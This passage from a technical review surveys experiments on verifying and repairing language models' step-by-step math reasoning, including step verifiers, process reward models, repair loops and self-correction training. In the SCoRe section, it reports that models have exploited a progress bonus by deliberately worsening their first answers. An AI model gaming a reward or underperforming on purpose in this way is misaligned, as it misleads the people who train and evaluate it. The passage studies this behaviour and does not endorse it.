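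They tested this on flawed solutions that the same verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes correctly rejected. They took the hidden state at the paragraph break before each check and calculated

strictness direction = average state before correct rejections − average state before false acceptances

Adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden states at paragraph breaks made the verifier stricter. In the example above, it then recalculated the expression and found the error. At the best setting, Qwen3-8B accepted a third fewer flawed solutions from ProcessBench's MATH subset. A second direction, calculated from flawless solutions, made it more lenient and cut false rejections by 56.5%. Changing the hidden states changed the verdicts, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

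Applying either direction to every solution reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. The full method, VerifySteer, first estimates whether the solution is correct and then chooses a direction. On ProcessBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3. That is about the same as a majority vote over four checks, but VerifySteer used a quarter of the compute. On Hard2Verify, it raised the score of a specially trained 20-billion-parameter verifier from 41.5 to 51.1, still well below GPT-5's.

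### The original error and its visible symptom

An error may become obvious only after the step that introduced it. A verifier that checks steps in order and stops at the first one it rejects may therefore flag a later step. In the solution about Mary's clients, for example, it may flag the incorrect sum in step 4 instead of the misreading in step 3.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PRO. It checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether the next step can build on it. Step 3 might pass the first check, since the problem mentions 500, but fail the second.

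When the two checks disagree, PRO splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. If the inconsistency remains, a model lists up to five steps that may have caused it. PRO rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and uses the results to choose the most likely source.

The gain was small on GSM8K, where solutions average about five steps. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 76.8% of first errors, compared with 71.0% for a method that only reads forwards. But PRO was less accurate on error-free solutions (90.7%, compared with 97.4%), so its F1 was only about one point higher. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods located the same share of errors.

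PRO helped more on longer chains. On an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, it scored slightly lower than the forward method at depth 2 (98.4% against 99.4%) but higher at depth 8 (56.5% against 46.6%). This fits the explanation that errors can spread through more steps in longer reasoning. The researchers report this comparison for only one model.

### Mistakes that the model later corrects

Sometimes the first wrong step doesn't make the final answer wrong. In one word-sorting solution from Tyen and colleagues' dataset, step 4 leaves "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list, but the final list includes it and is correct. The dataset still marks step 4 as the mistake.

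Reasoning models often recover from errors in their working. Von Recum and colleagues inserted false steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the working of nine open models, then let each model continue. The models usually reached the right answer, especially the larger ones, although some insertions more than tripled the length of the working. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so recovery may be rarer on harder problems.

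Such recoveries are one reason labels from sampled continuations can mark a wrong step as correct. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, have a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the example of Mary's clients, the hard label of step 3 would change from 1 to 0 if the one successful continuation explicitly corrected the misreading. A continuation that used the right figure without mentioning the error would still count as a success.

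Correcting the labels raised their F1 against human judgments from 0.52 to 0.69 for one of the models that generated continuations. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels. Further training, with labels replaced where they differed strongly from the PRM's predictions, raised the score to 57.4.

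*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) removes corrected mistakes instead of labelling them. A model first condenses the long working into a direct solution, leaving out abandoned attempts and steps that the working later overturned, and the verifier then checks this summary. This suits a repair loop better, because cutting the original working at a corrected mistake would discard the good steps after it. But if the summary omits or fixes a mistake that the working never corrected, the verifier approves an argument that differs from the original.

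OPV's results also distinguish detecting an error from locating it. On ProcessBench, gpt-oss-120B correctly judged whether a solution contained an error in 96.2% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 84.7% when it also had to name the exact step. On the harder OPV-Bench, its accuracies were 75.6% and 57.9%, compared with 83.1% and 71.9% for the 32-billion-parameter OPV verifier.

Kong and colleagues had experts distinguish recoverable errors in proofs, such as a slip in notation, from fatal ones that invalidate the argument. A loop that discards everything from the first error of any kind onward would still remove a later fatal error, but it might also discard several pages of valid proof because of a slip in notation.

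### Solutions rewritten to satisfy the verifier

From the second round of a repair loop onwards, the verifier judges solutions that a reviser has already rewritten to satisfy it. A benchmark score is weak evidence of how well it judges them.

Suppose half of the wrong solutions in a benchmark contain obvious errors, which a verifier always catches, and half contain subtle errors, which it accepts 40% of the time. Its false acceptance rate is then 20%. If the reviser replaces the obvious errors with subtle ones after they are rejected, the rate rises to 40% in the next round, even though the verifier hasn't changed. The rate would be even higher if the reviser adopted the verifier's misreading, as in the loop that changed Mary's correct answer from 250 to 350.

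Results on first attempts show that error detection depends on which model wrote the solution. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in other models' solutions, and that errors by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on solutions from older models do poorly on those from newer ones. To measure how revision affects detection, experts would have to label the solutions from each round separately.

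## Experiments in repairing reasoning from step-level feedback

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench test only whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps. Some researchers have passed these error judgments to a reviser and counted how many answers were right afterwards. Their methods differ mainly in how they choose the step to rewrite and which version they return.

### Four repair methods

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, treat when to revise, where to start and how to rewrite as separate problems. Their system works as follows:

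1. The solver writes a draft.
2. A step verifier scores each step. The first step with a score below 0.5 counts as the first error.
3. A reviser writes two new solutions. For the global revision, it sees the question and the draft and may start again from scratch. For the local revision, it also sees a marker in front of the suspect step and keeps the steps before it.
4. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the draft and both revisions, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

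The ORM's scores determine when to revise, because a revision replaces the draft only if it scores higher. The ORM is less useful for locating the error, since it learns how often the solver succeeds. If the solver usually fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before the solver has written any steps.

The step verifier trains on labels like Math-Shepherd's hard labels, with eight continuations per step, but a successful continuation counts only if it uses the results of the steps before it. This excludes some continuations that ignore a wrong step and start afresh. On GSM8K with a 13-billion-parameter model, the step verifier judged 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for the ORM. The ORM was better at judging final answers (85% against 80%). The reference labels for the steps also came from sampled continuations, so the 81% does not measure agreement with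 human judgments.

StepCo, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps only one solution at a time. Its verifier, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, estimates the probability p(i) that step i leads to the right answer. In round t, the suspect step is

k(t) = the smallest i ≥ k(t − 1) for which p(i) < 0.5

The feedback is a sentence stating the probability that this step leads to the correct answer (0.2 for step 3 in the earlier example of Mary's clients). The reviser keeps the steps before this one and rewrites the rest, for at most five rounds.

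With GPT-3.5-Turbo on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy peaked at 56.9% at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 raised the average number of rounds to 4.4 and slightly lowered accuracy. The main comparison uses this peak accuracy as its test result, so the 56.9% is probably a little too high.

StepCo's feedback contains no explanation of the error. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that writes one. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program to test the step, reads the program's output, and answers "Yes" or "No". The step's score is the probability the verifier gives to "Yes". During repair, the solver receives the analyses of the rejected steps and writes a new solution.

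GenPRM's training labels compare the chance of success before and after a step:

progress = success rate after the step / success rate before it

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. In the example with Mary's clients, the ratio for step 3 is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, so the step counts as wrong even though its hard label was 1. Zhao and colleagues also discarded every solution on which a language-model judge disagreed with any label, which removed about half of them.

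RoCo-Rethink, by Deng and colleagues, needs no separate verifier. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router gives each expert a probability for each token (a short piece of text) and sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities. Deng and colleagues add up the probabilities of the selected experts, rescale the totals within each layer of the network, and average them across layers. They then calculate three numbers for each step:

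- M, the average total over all the step's tokens
- H, the average over its first three tokens
- D, the standard deviation across its tokens

They rescale each number to run from 0 to 1 across the solution. The step's confidence is

C = M + H − D

The model regenerates the solution from the step with the lowest C, for at most three rounds. For questions with a short answer, the method returns the most common answer among the original solution and all rewrites, with ties going to the latest. A single bad rewrite can therefore be outvoted, whereas in StepCo it replaces the old solution.

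C is a weak signal of quality. Deng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the three routing numbers to recognise the steps that a PRM had scored lowest. The classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on the model's output probabilities did worse in 13 of 18 comparisons.

### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

On GSM8K, StepCo raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 78.6% to 87.0% with up to five rounds of revision. The revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one on 13.7% of problems and a right answer into a wrong one on 5.3%. StepCo therefore fixed about 64% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled about 7% of the initially right ones. These rates are cumulative and don't apply to a single round.

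For comparison, Wu and colleagues prompted the same model to find and correct mistakes without a separate verifier. The model fixed about 44% of the wrong answers but made 18% of the right ones wrong, and accuracy fell to 73.6%. With the verifier's feedback, it had fixed more wrong answers and made fewer right ones wrong.

In GLoRe, the reviser did badly when it had to decide for itself whether a draft needed changing. The 13-billion-parameter model's first drafts solved 53% of GSM8K problems. Global revision fixed 28% of the wrong drafts, which alone would have added 13 points. But revising every draft this way raised accuracy by at most one point, so the reviser must have made nearly a quarter of the correct drafts wrong. When the outcome reward model (ORM) chose among the draft, the global revision and the local revision, accuracy rose to 65%.

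The ORM also missed some successful repairs. For 41% of the wrong drafts, at least one of the two revisions was right, so a perfect selector would have reached about 72% accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM as a critic for two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy kept rising over three rounds of revision, and it rose further than when the models criticised themselves or received critiques from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The gain was only a few points, as all the averages lie between roughly 46% and 52%. They report only net accuracy for this test, so revision could have made a substantial number of correct answers wrong without this showing in the results.

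### The value of knowing where the error is

Deng and colleagues provide the cleanest test of whether the choice of step matters, because they also ran the same loop with a randomly chosen cutting point. Three rounds of random cutting raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the model, while cutting at the least confident step raised it by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Extra generation alone therefore explains little of the gain. Tyen and colleagues likewise found that repairs worked better at the true location of a mistake than at a random one.

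RoCo-Rethink's choice of step could still be improved. For solutions with wrong answers, Deng and colleagues regenerated the text from every possible cutting point to find which one most often led to the right answer. RoCo-Rethink chose a best cutting point in 58% of cases, compared with 51% for random choice. The random figure is high partly because several cutting points can tie for best.

Wu and colleagues compared StepCo with PathCo, a variant that revises the whole solution if the average step score is too low. StepCo did better on all five benchmarks, with the largest difference on MATH500 (56.9% against 47.7%). But PathCo differs from StepCo in two ways. It doesn't identify the suspect step, and it revises less often when there is one bad step among several good ones. If the steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, StepCo would rewrite the third step, but PathCo would accept the solution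 because the average is 0.76.

GLoRe reports a smaller benefit from marking where the error is. Local revision, which uses a marker, fixed 28.3% of the 13-billion-parameter model's wrong GSM8K drafts, and global revision, which does not, fixed 28.1%. The gap is small partly because the step verifier sometimes marks the wrong step. When the less accurate ORM placed the marker, local revision fixed only 26.2%.

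Continuing from correct first steps can also be a mistake. Havrilla and colleagues give the example of a solver that has trouble dividing by fractions. If its valid first steps lead to such a division, a local revision has to attempt it again, while a global revision can choose a method that avoids it. Local revision works better when a nearly complete solution has an error at the end. The two kinds of revision fixed largely different problems, so together they could fix 41%.

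The verifier's accuracy mattered less than one might expect from ProcessBench scores. When Wu and colleagues replaced StepCo's verifier with the Math-Shepherd PRM, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average over eight benchmarks fell only from 84.7% to 83.8%, even though PRMs of that kind do poorly on ProcessBench. Most of the eight benchmarks contain short school problems, where cutting off a solution one or two steps too early does little harm. Cutting it off too late, which keeps the error, would do more harm in a long solution.

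### Repair compared with extra sampling

The tokens a repair loop uses to revise a solution could instead be used to generate several independent solutions. With GPT-4o, StepCo averaged 94.1% accuracy on the eight benchmarks, compared with 91.7% for best-of-10, which generates ten solutions and selects the one the verifier scores highest. Both methods used the same verifier, and StepCo used 77.8% fewer tokens. After one round, StepCo's average was 92.3%, already higher than that of best-of-10.

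Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to repeated mistakes. They found that in 21.2% of best-of-10's failures, none of the ten solutions was correct. In one example, the three top-scoring solutions all had an algebraic mistake in the second step. In the remaining failures, at least one solution was correct, but the verifier selected a wrong one.

The comparison favours StepCo in two ways. First, best-of-10 always generates ten solutions, while StepCo stops as soon as every step passes, so part of the token saving comes from early stopping. A sampler that generated one solution at a time and stopped at the first to pass would also save tokens, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. Second, their best-of-10 selects by average step score, which can be high even when one wrong step ruins the solution. Some of StepCo's 2.4-point advantage may come from this weak selection rule.

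GPT-4o was already close to the maximum on most of these benchmarks. StepCo's lead over best-of-10 was larger on level 5 of MATH500, the hardest level, where it scored 61.2% against 53.7%. With Llama-3-8B as the solver, the lead shrank to 1.4 points across all of MATH500. All three solvers in the study, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, are far behind the models of late 2026.

Havrilla and colleagues came closer to comparing the methods at equal computation. Their system writes a draft and two revisions, so they compared it with the best of three independent solutions, again chosen by the ORM. Repair scored about eight points higher on GSM8K. However, the reviser had received extra training on pairs of wrong and right solutions and the baseline solver had not, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from seeing the draft. The Llama-2 models in the experiment are also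 weak by present standards, and even the larger one left nearly half of GSM8K unsolved before revision.

RoCo-Rethink generates at most three partial rewrites after its first solution, while the majority-vote baseline generates eight complete solutions. RoCo-Rethink beat that baseline on all six benchmarks with all three models. The strongest competing method on average was LECO, an earlier method that Deng and colleagues ran in the same loop but with confidence calculated from output probabilities. RoCo-Rethink beat LECO by an average of 1.2, 1.9 and 1.5 points for the three models. Both methods were allowed the same number of rounds, so this comparison isolates the value of the routing signal fairly well.

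The comparison with majority voting is harder to trust because the baseline may be unusually weak. Eight votes raised GSM8K accuracy by only about one point for each model. Wu and colleagues used a different model, Llama-3-8B, and found that ten votes raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 86.9%. The three mixture-of-experts models also date from 2024, and the best solved only 21% of MATH500 problems without help.

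Deng and colleagues also transferred the signal to models without experts. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelled solutions with its routing confidence, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict those labels from the text. When this verifier, called RoCo-PRM, chose the step to rewrite, Llama-3.1-8B's average over six benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 58.9%. That was 1.6 points higher than with the better of two other PRMs trained on automatic labels. The comparison did not include a PRM trained on human labels or, for the models without experts, a majority vote.

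GenPRM shows that a verifier can improve with more computation. On ProcessBench, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 with one critique per step and 80.5 when it averaged over eight. A verifier trained on the same data to answer without a critique scored 60.0. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 82.6 with eight critiques, below the 83.7 of QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that wrote the critiques in GenPRM's training data.

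With eight critiques, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat a 72-billion-parameter PRM that scored 78.3 in a single pass, but the two used different amounts of computation. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents the main advantage of generative PRMs as being able to use more computation for verification, since a discriminative PRM uses a fixed amount. The extended version of *GenPRM* (2025) lists the extra computation as a limitation.

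Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this extra computation when GenPRM chose among finished solutions to problems from a 2023 American mathematics contest. With a small token budget, a majority vote without a verifier was more accurate than GenPRM, which was ahead only with a large budget. They did not make the same comparison for repair, so their results don't show whether the tokens used for critiques and revisions would have improved accuracy more if used for extra samples.

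### Training a model to correct itself

In all these loops, something outside the model determines whether a solution needs changing, or where. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to do both itself. After the model's first attempt, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct the error if there was one, using the same instruction whether the attempt was right or wrong.

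Kumar and colleagues' starting model for mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse after this instruction. They tried fine-tuning it on examples of correction before turning to reinforcement learning with their own method, SCoRe. The table shows the results on MATH, with the last two columns as shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
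|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A dataset made up only of successful corrections has no examples of the model leaving a right answer alone, and the model trained on it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both solutions were right to their other dataset, the model trained on it stopped correcting its answers altogether.

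They identified two reasons for these failures. The first is a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the model's own. As fine-tuning continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote. Training on fresh data from the current model can remove this mismatch.

The other reason is that a model can score well in training without learning to correct its mistakes, by making its first attempt as good as possible and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had the same result. Both attempts improved, but the difference between them hardly changed.

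SCoRe makes this shortcut less attractive in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model thus has to improve the second attempt without simply improving the first. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the reward for the second includes a bonus for progress:

reward = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

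Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used α = 10 when they implemented SCoRe on newer models, so correcting a wrong answer earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −10.

With the bonus, a model earns more by failing first and then succeeding (11 points over both attempts) than by being right twice (2 points). Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing models exploit rewards of this kind by making their first answers worse. Kumar and colleagues' results show no large effect of that sort. First-attempt accuracy improved on MATH and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, a difference of two out of 164 programming problems.

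Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction on MATH lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of that improvement, 14.4 points, came from spoiling fewer right answers, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong ones. The SCoRe-trained model spoiled about 2% of its right first answers, compared with 30% for the original model, and fixed 14.5% of its wrong ones, compared with about 10%.

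The results were different for programming. With the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, SCoRe raised the share of HumanEval problems that went from wrong to right on the second attempt from 7.9% to 15.2%, and lowered the share that went from right to wrong from 4.9% to 3.0%. Accuracy on the second attempt reached 64.6%.

Kumar and colleagues compared correction with independent sampling using equal numbers of solutions, which most studies of repair don't do. They allowed 32 solutions per problem and took a majority vote. Sampling all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and correcting each once raised it by 10.5. The model had been specially trained in correction, so the result doesn't show that the same split would be better for an ordinary model. They also trained only one round of correction, and both Gemini models are now old.

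### Right answers under wrong criticism

SCoRe's instruction contains no argument, but a critic in a repair loop may supply one that is detailed and mistaken. Abbasloo and Cheng tested how models respond to such arguments. They gave every model the same first answers to 327 questions, along with arguments from 17 sources, including stronger models, against those answers. They compared the original Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with versions trained by SCoRe and other methods.

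SCoRe had improved the models' first answers, but it gave little protection against wrong arguments. Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong argument in 53.4% of cases before SCoRe and 49.6% after. For Gemma-2 9B, the figure rose only from 24.8% to 31.9%. These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues, who only asked models to look again, because such a request is easier to resist than an argument.

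Abbasloo and Cheng's own method trains the model on such arguments. The model answers a question, writes an argument against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the argument is right, and answers again. Training rewards a correct first answer, a correct judgment and a correct final answer. It penalizes the model when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one and when it rejects a valid correction.

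After this training, both models kept 89.4% of their correct answers when presented with wrong arguments, but they also accepted correct corrections less often. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 84.0% to 58.3%, and Gemma-2 9B's fell from 93.2% to 63.0%.

Whether the trained or the original model is better for a repair loop depends on how often the critic is right. In cases where either the first answer or the criticism is right, the trained Qwen3-8B would, at these rates, give more right final answers than the original if fewer than about 58% of the criticisms are right. Above that, the original does better. For Gemma-2 9B, the break-even point is about 68%. Training that reduces damage can therefore lower accuracy when the critic is reliable.

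### Correction within one chain of thought

Later reasoning models check and correct their work in one long chain of thought before they answer, without needing an instruction between attempts. In DeepSeek's R1 project, this behaviour developed without rewards for individual steps. As training continued, the model wrote longer chains and began to reassess its earlier steps.

In this kind of correction, unlike in step-level repair, the model can still see the faulty step and can return to any earlier point or abandon the whole approach. It can also combine its reasoning with outside evidence. When Zhao and colleagues generated training data for GenPRM, QwQ-32B sometimes revised its analysis of a step after the output of its own code contradicted that analysis.

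The fix and damage rates of such a model are hard to measure because the chain has no marked first answer to compare with the last. Von Recum and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors, and reasoning models usually recovered from them. But a model's own errors may be harder for it to notice than inserted ones.

The revisers in GLoRe, StepCo, RoCo-Rethink and the GenPRM test were not long-chain reasoning models, so a current model may correct many of the same mistakes before answering. A verifier can then help only with errors that the model misses in its own checks, and the fix rate for those could be much lower than StepCo's 64% on GSM8K.

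## Experiments in which feedback does not fix the output

A repair can fail because the feedback is missing or wrong, or because the feedback is right and the reviser doesn't act on it. In the solution that gives Mary 500 clients on day 3, for example, a model reviewing its own work may approve the mistake and then have nothing to repair. But a model may also read a correct note that 500 is the total for all three days and still answer 500. A better verifier would help only in the first case. To measure how often a reviser fails to act on correct feedback, researchers have to supply feedback they know is correct.

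### Models reviewing their own answers

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested models without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains only when, like those studies, they used the correct answer to decide when to stop.

| Model and test | First answer | After revision, stopping once right | After two rounds without help |
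|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the loop checks each answer against the correct one and stops at the first match, the damage rate is zero by design, because the reviser never receives a right answer. Anyone who already has the correct answers has little need for the model.

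The stopping rule reveals even more about the correct answer on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the remaining options would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers, and GPT-4's to 91.0%, above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing.

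Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The researchers also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy above the first answers' accuracy.

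"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" gives two more reasons why published gains could be misleading. The first is that the review request may contain clearer instructions than the original prompt, as it did in one writing task. With the original prompt, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model scored 81.8% without self-correction and 75.1% with it. The second reason is that the methods being compared may use different amounts of computation. On GSM8K, a debate between several copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

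In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues cite a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which similarly concluded that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons in the wider literature had often exaggerated the benefits of self-correction. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly and colleagues tested models on planning, graph colouring, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They chose these problems because a program can check both the answer and the model's criticism of it. They compared self-criticism with criticism from a sound verifier, and also ran a version that gave the model no criticism and repeated the original prompt until the verifier approved an answer. They recommend leaving verification to external, sound systems.

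### Tests on newer models

Huang and colleagues tested only models that predate today's reasoning models, which already check their work before they answer. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied four established self-correction prompts to two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The five tasks were the Game of 24, word sorting, finding checkmate in one move, and two sets of AIME problems from different years.

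All four prompts lowered both models' average accuracy, from 73% to between 49% and 72% for o3-mini and from 69% to between 45% and 63% for DeepSeek-R1. The worst results came from a prompt that has the model write and apply a checklist. With that prompt, o3-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 dropped from 86.7% to zero, which looks more like a broken answer format than bad reasoning. But the other three prompts also lowered average accuracy, by one to three points for o3-mini and six to fourteen for DeepSeek-R1.

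Wan and colleagues' own method did better. The model first writes an abstract description of the task, with its variables and constraints, then solves the problem again. This raised o3-mini's average to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's to 72%. Some of the gain may come from stating the problem more clearly, as in Huang and colleagues' writing task, rather than from correcting the first answer.

Unaided revision can also raise accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, GSM8K and causal inference. A single round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 for reading comprehension. On GSM8K, however, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.2% of its right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy by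 6.5 percentage points.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a more accurate model, gained nothing. It fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers on GSM8K but made 31 of its 1,220 right ones wrong. The 2.5% damage rate cancelled the 27% fix rate because so few answers were wrong to begin with. This test understates the model's ability because a 1,024-token limit cut off about half of its first chains of thought.

Llama-3.1-8B improves much more in the same study, from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is a strangely low starting point, since Wu and colleagues measured 79.5% on GSM8K for the older Llama-3-8B. Something in the set-up probably made many of the first answers wrong, and a second pass could correct some of them without any improvement in reasoning.

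Stav and colleagues looked for tasks on which self-correction should work. One was the satisfiability problem, in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Across five models, a second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of problems. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

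On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, self-correction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 9.3%, losing more than a quarter of the answers it had initially got right. On another benchmark, language models rated how easily someone could check the answers to each type of question. Self-correction tended to help more on the types rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

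This narrows Huang and colleagues' conclusion. A model's feedback on its own work is useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For long chains of reasoning, checking the answer may require the same insight as finding it.

External feedback does not help a model that accepts it blindly. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how chemistry models responded when told that an answer was wrong, whether it was or not. It found that the models abandoned 22–32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. After the last stage of training, the false and true verdicts together lowered accuracy by about nine points. The models responded to the verdict as if it were an instruction to change the answer. In a repair loop, a verifier's false rejections would seriously damage such a model's work, and even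 its correct rejections would fix little.

### Feedback written with the correct answer in hand

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, made the feedback as good as they could and measured how much of it the reviser used. Their loop works as follows:

1. A solver model answers a question, and the loop ends if the answer is right.
2. If it is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini receives the correct answer, a full solution where the dataset has one, and all the earlier attempts. It explains what went wrong without giving the answer away.
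3. A filter masks the final answer if it appears in the explanation.
4. The solver tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt.

The loop ran for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included AIME 2024, general-knowledge questions and long multiplication. As in the earlier studies that Huang and colleagues criticised, the loop stopped at a right answer, so accuracy couldn't fall. That design suits this experiment, which was meant to find how many wrong answers good feedback could fix.

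Accuracy usually rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then much more slowly. Some slowing is expected because each round leaves fewer wrong answers to fix. But if every wrong answer had a 30% chance of correction in each round, ten rounds would fix 97% of them, and the solvers ended well short of that.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared each solver with a ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached if it had acted on all the feedback. The ceiling was lower on tasks where the feedback was poor. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were still 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

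The shortfall on GPQA is surprising because each question has only four options, so a solver that eliminated each rejected option would need at most three corrections. On two other multiple-choice tests, solvers often repeated the same one or two options over many rounds, even though the feedback had already rejected them.

Better feedback did produce more repairs. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On AIME, that gain is eight more of the 30 problems solved.

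To find out why some problems remained unsolved after ten rounds, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort Claude 3.7's failures by cause: poor feedback, the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, or other problems, such as ambiguous questions. Human annotators checked 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time.

Claude 3.7 with extended thinking had received good feedback in all of its remaining failures on AIME, 85.7% on GPQA, 71.7% on TriviaQA (general knowledge) and 62.8% on MMLU Pro (many subjects). The AIME figure can cover only a few problems. On MMLU Pro, poor feedback accounted for 30.8% of the failures, even though the feedback's author had the correct answer.

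Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call failures under good feedback "feedback resistance", whether the solver repeats its old answer or adopts the correction but can't carry out the corrected calculation. Inability to do the calculation probably explains part of the result on an unfamiliar task, multiplying numbers using base-16 rules. No solver exceeded 20% accuracy on this task after ten rounds, while both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. The feedback on the base-16 problems was also worse, which lowered the accuracy the solvers could be expected to reach, but they fell short of even that level.

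The researchers raised the sampling temperature in each round to make the answers more varied and less repetitive, but this alone helped very little. They then had the model generate 25 answers per round and discarded any it had already given. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the ceiling. On the multiple-choice tests, some of this gain came from the program, rather than the solver, ruling out options already tried.

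### Possible explanations for the unused feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for these failures. To check whether solvers resist corrections about familiar subjects, they compared accuracy gains with how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and found no consistent link. The number of reasoning steps that a problem requires also hardly mattered. There was little overlap between the problems on which different models stayed wrong, so the solvers were not all failing on one set of especially difficult questions.

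Confidence did predict the outcome. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 responses to the same prompt and grouped them by final answer. If P(C) is the estimated probability of group C, the semantic entropy is

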